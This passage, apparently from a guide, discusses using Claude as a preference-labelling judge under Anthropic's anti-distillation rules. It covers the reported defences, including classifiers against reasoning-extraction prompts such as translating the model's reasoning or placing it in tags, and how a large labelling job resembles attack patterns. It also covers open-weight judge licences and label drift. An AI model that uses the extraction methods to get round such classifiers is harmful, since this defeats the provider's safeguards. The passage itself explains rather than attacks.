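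A legitimate labelling project can resemble these campaigns. Labelling Tülu 3's 271,409 pairs in both orders would take about 543,000 requests, more than Anthropic's minimum count for Xiaomi, and nearly all of them would repeat the same instructions. Anthropic lists high volume in a narrow area and highly repetitive prompts among the signs of an attack. It also looks for coordination across many accounts, so a customer should run the job from one account under its own name.

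### Could the defences change an ordinary customer's labels?

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Because the reported drop is in reasoning, it doesn't show that companies collect fewer verdicts.

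The defences fall into three groups, according to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the announcement:

1. **Limits on access to reasoning.** API accounts created after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the conversation that came before Claude's reasoning when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5.
2. **Classifiers.** These block attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning or write it inside particular tags. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%.
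3. **Costs for repeated attempts.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block.

None of these changes a verdict. The limit on editing doesn't affect a judge that receives each pair in a fresh request, though it could affect a script that swaps the two responses inside an existing conversation. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 540 of the 543,000 requests would fail, which would cost under $7 at Opus 5.5's prices. But 0.1% is an average over all kinds of traffic, and failures may cluster on certain prompts, so a developer should check which pairs lost their labels before dropping them. Asking the judge for a two-sentence explanation is unlikely to cause trouble, but asking for its complete reasoning between tags looks a lot like Alibaba's method.

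In February, Anthropic said that it was developing model-level safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". A commenter on Hacker News found this extremely concerning. Such a safeguard could in principle worsen the answers sent to an account that Anthropic wrongly suspected, and the customer would get no error message. Anthropic hasn't said that it degrades anyone's verdicts in this way.

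A developer can watch for it by sending the judge the same 400 oracle-labelled pairs every week. Suppose the judge normally gets 340 right. If something began reversing a tenth of its labels, about 34 right verdicts would become wrong and about 6 wrong ones would become right, whereas ordinary variation between runs should produce roughly equal numbers of each. The same test would catch an accidental change in the judge, which is probably the more likely problem.

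Hiding the reasoning also gives only limited protection. In Anthropic's tests, as 许 reports them, a student model trained on Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries of it still scored 71.8%. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and its API's reasoning summaries. The trained model's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a set of tasks that use apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified. If a model can learn this much from answers and summaries, hiding the reasoning won't stop someone who only wants a "1" or a "2". The provider would have to refuse the request or close the account.

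OpenAI has taken a similar approach, described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. The same objection applies to a model used as a judge, because hidden reasoning makes it harder to find out why a label was wrong.

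### Objections to the restriction

The simplest complaint is that Anthropic can't enforce the rule. Commenters on Hacker News argued that companies already ignore it on such a scale that lawyers won't stop them. The October figures suggest that enforcement has some effect, and 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. But a company that labels a modest number of pairs and never publishes its method would be very hard to catch, so in practice the rule mostly constrains developers who read and follow their contracts.

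Others see the restriction as a way to hold back competitors, and Anthropic is fairly open about this. On its help page, it objects to customers who use its infrastructure and investment "to build direct competitors to our service", and describes such restrictions as standard across the industry. A developer who switches from Claude to GPT or Gemini faces much the same ban.

People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate training method, and Fortune (2026) presented the February accusations as part of an argument over where theft ends and standard practice begins. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, reads Anthropic as in effect calling it illegal for a competitor to distil its models, and examines whether that is true. Anthropic reserves "illicit distillation" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale,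 which typically involve fake accounts and stolen cards or keys. A developer who trains a chatbot on labels bought under their own name may break the contract, but is in a different position from the companies in the table because they do none of these things.

Anthropic's main reply is that models trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safety measures, and that nobody at Anthropic can see how people use those models. Some of Claude's protection comes from separate classifiers and from staff who ban accounts, and a model trained on Claude's outputs can't copy either. This partly answers critics who ask how copying a cautious model could produce a reckless one. Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects.

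This argument is reasonable for millions of reasoning transcripts but much weaker for preference labels on a student's own answers. Those labels contain no worked solutions, and a judge that prefers refusals of harmful requests would push the student towards refusing them. The argument is somewhat stronger when a lab uses Claude as the reward model for large-scale reinforcement learning, where its verdicts could guide the student to new abilities. D.4 treats both cases the same way.

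### What open-weight judges allow

A developer who can't get approval can use a judge whose weights are free to download. The licences differ in how they treat a student trained on the judge's labels:

| Judge | Licence | Effect on a student trained on its labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Apache 2.0 | No ban on competing models |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | No ban, and DeepSeek expressly allows distillation |
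| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta's community licence | Allowed, but if the developer distributes the student, its name must begin with "Llama" |

Meta's naming rule applies to any model that someone improves with Llama's "outputs or results", which seems broad enough to include a one-letter verdict. OpenAI's open model doesn't carry the restriction that OpenAI puts on its hosted models. If a developer uses an open model through a hosting company, that company's terms also apply.

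Companies also build commercial products directly on open weights. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition trained its coding model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. But an open licence from one company doesn't settle another company's claims. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and a cautious developer might prefer a judge other than Qwen for that reason alone.

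The loss in quality depends on the task and may be small, since GPT-OSS-120B matched Claude Opus 4.7 at passing or failing mathematical proofs.

### When the judge changes or disappears

A developer can save the exact judge along with the dataset if its weights are open, but a hosted judge is available only while the provider offers it. Anthropic can end a customer's contract for any reason, or change its terms, with 30 days' notice. The changes don't apply retroactively, so it helps to keep a copy of the terms that were in force when Claude produced the labels.

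Replacing one judge with another can change many labels even if both are equally accurate. Suppose the old judge and the new one each agree with the oracle on 85% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they give the same verdict on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of pairs. A researcher who rebuilt the dataset with the new judge would get a different label on about one pair in four. Real judges share some mistakes, so the difference would usually be smaller.

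The change does more harm if it happens partway through a project. If the old judge labelled the travel agent's European bookings and the new one labelled its Asian bookings, the student could learn two standards for a good trip. The developer can have both judges label the same few hundred pairs while the old one is still available, or relabel everything with the new one. It also helps to save the judge's exact version, the full prompt, the order of the responses, the date and the raw reply for each label.

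Publishing the labels would let other researchers repeat the training even after the judge model is no longer available. But anyone could also download Claude's labels and use them to train a competing chatbot. D.4 forbids supporting such an attempt, and it isn't clear whether publishing a dataset for research would count as support. This is another question to raise when asking Anthropic for approval.
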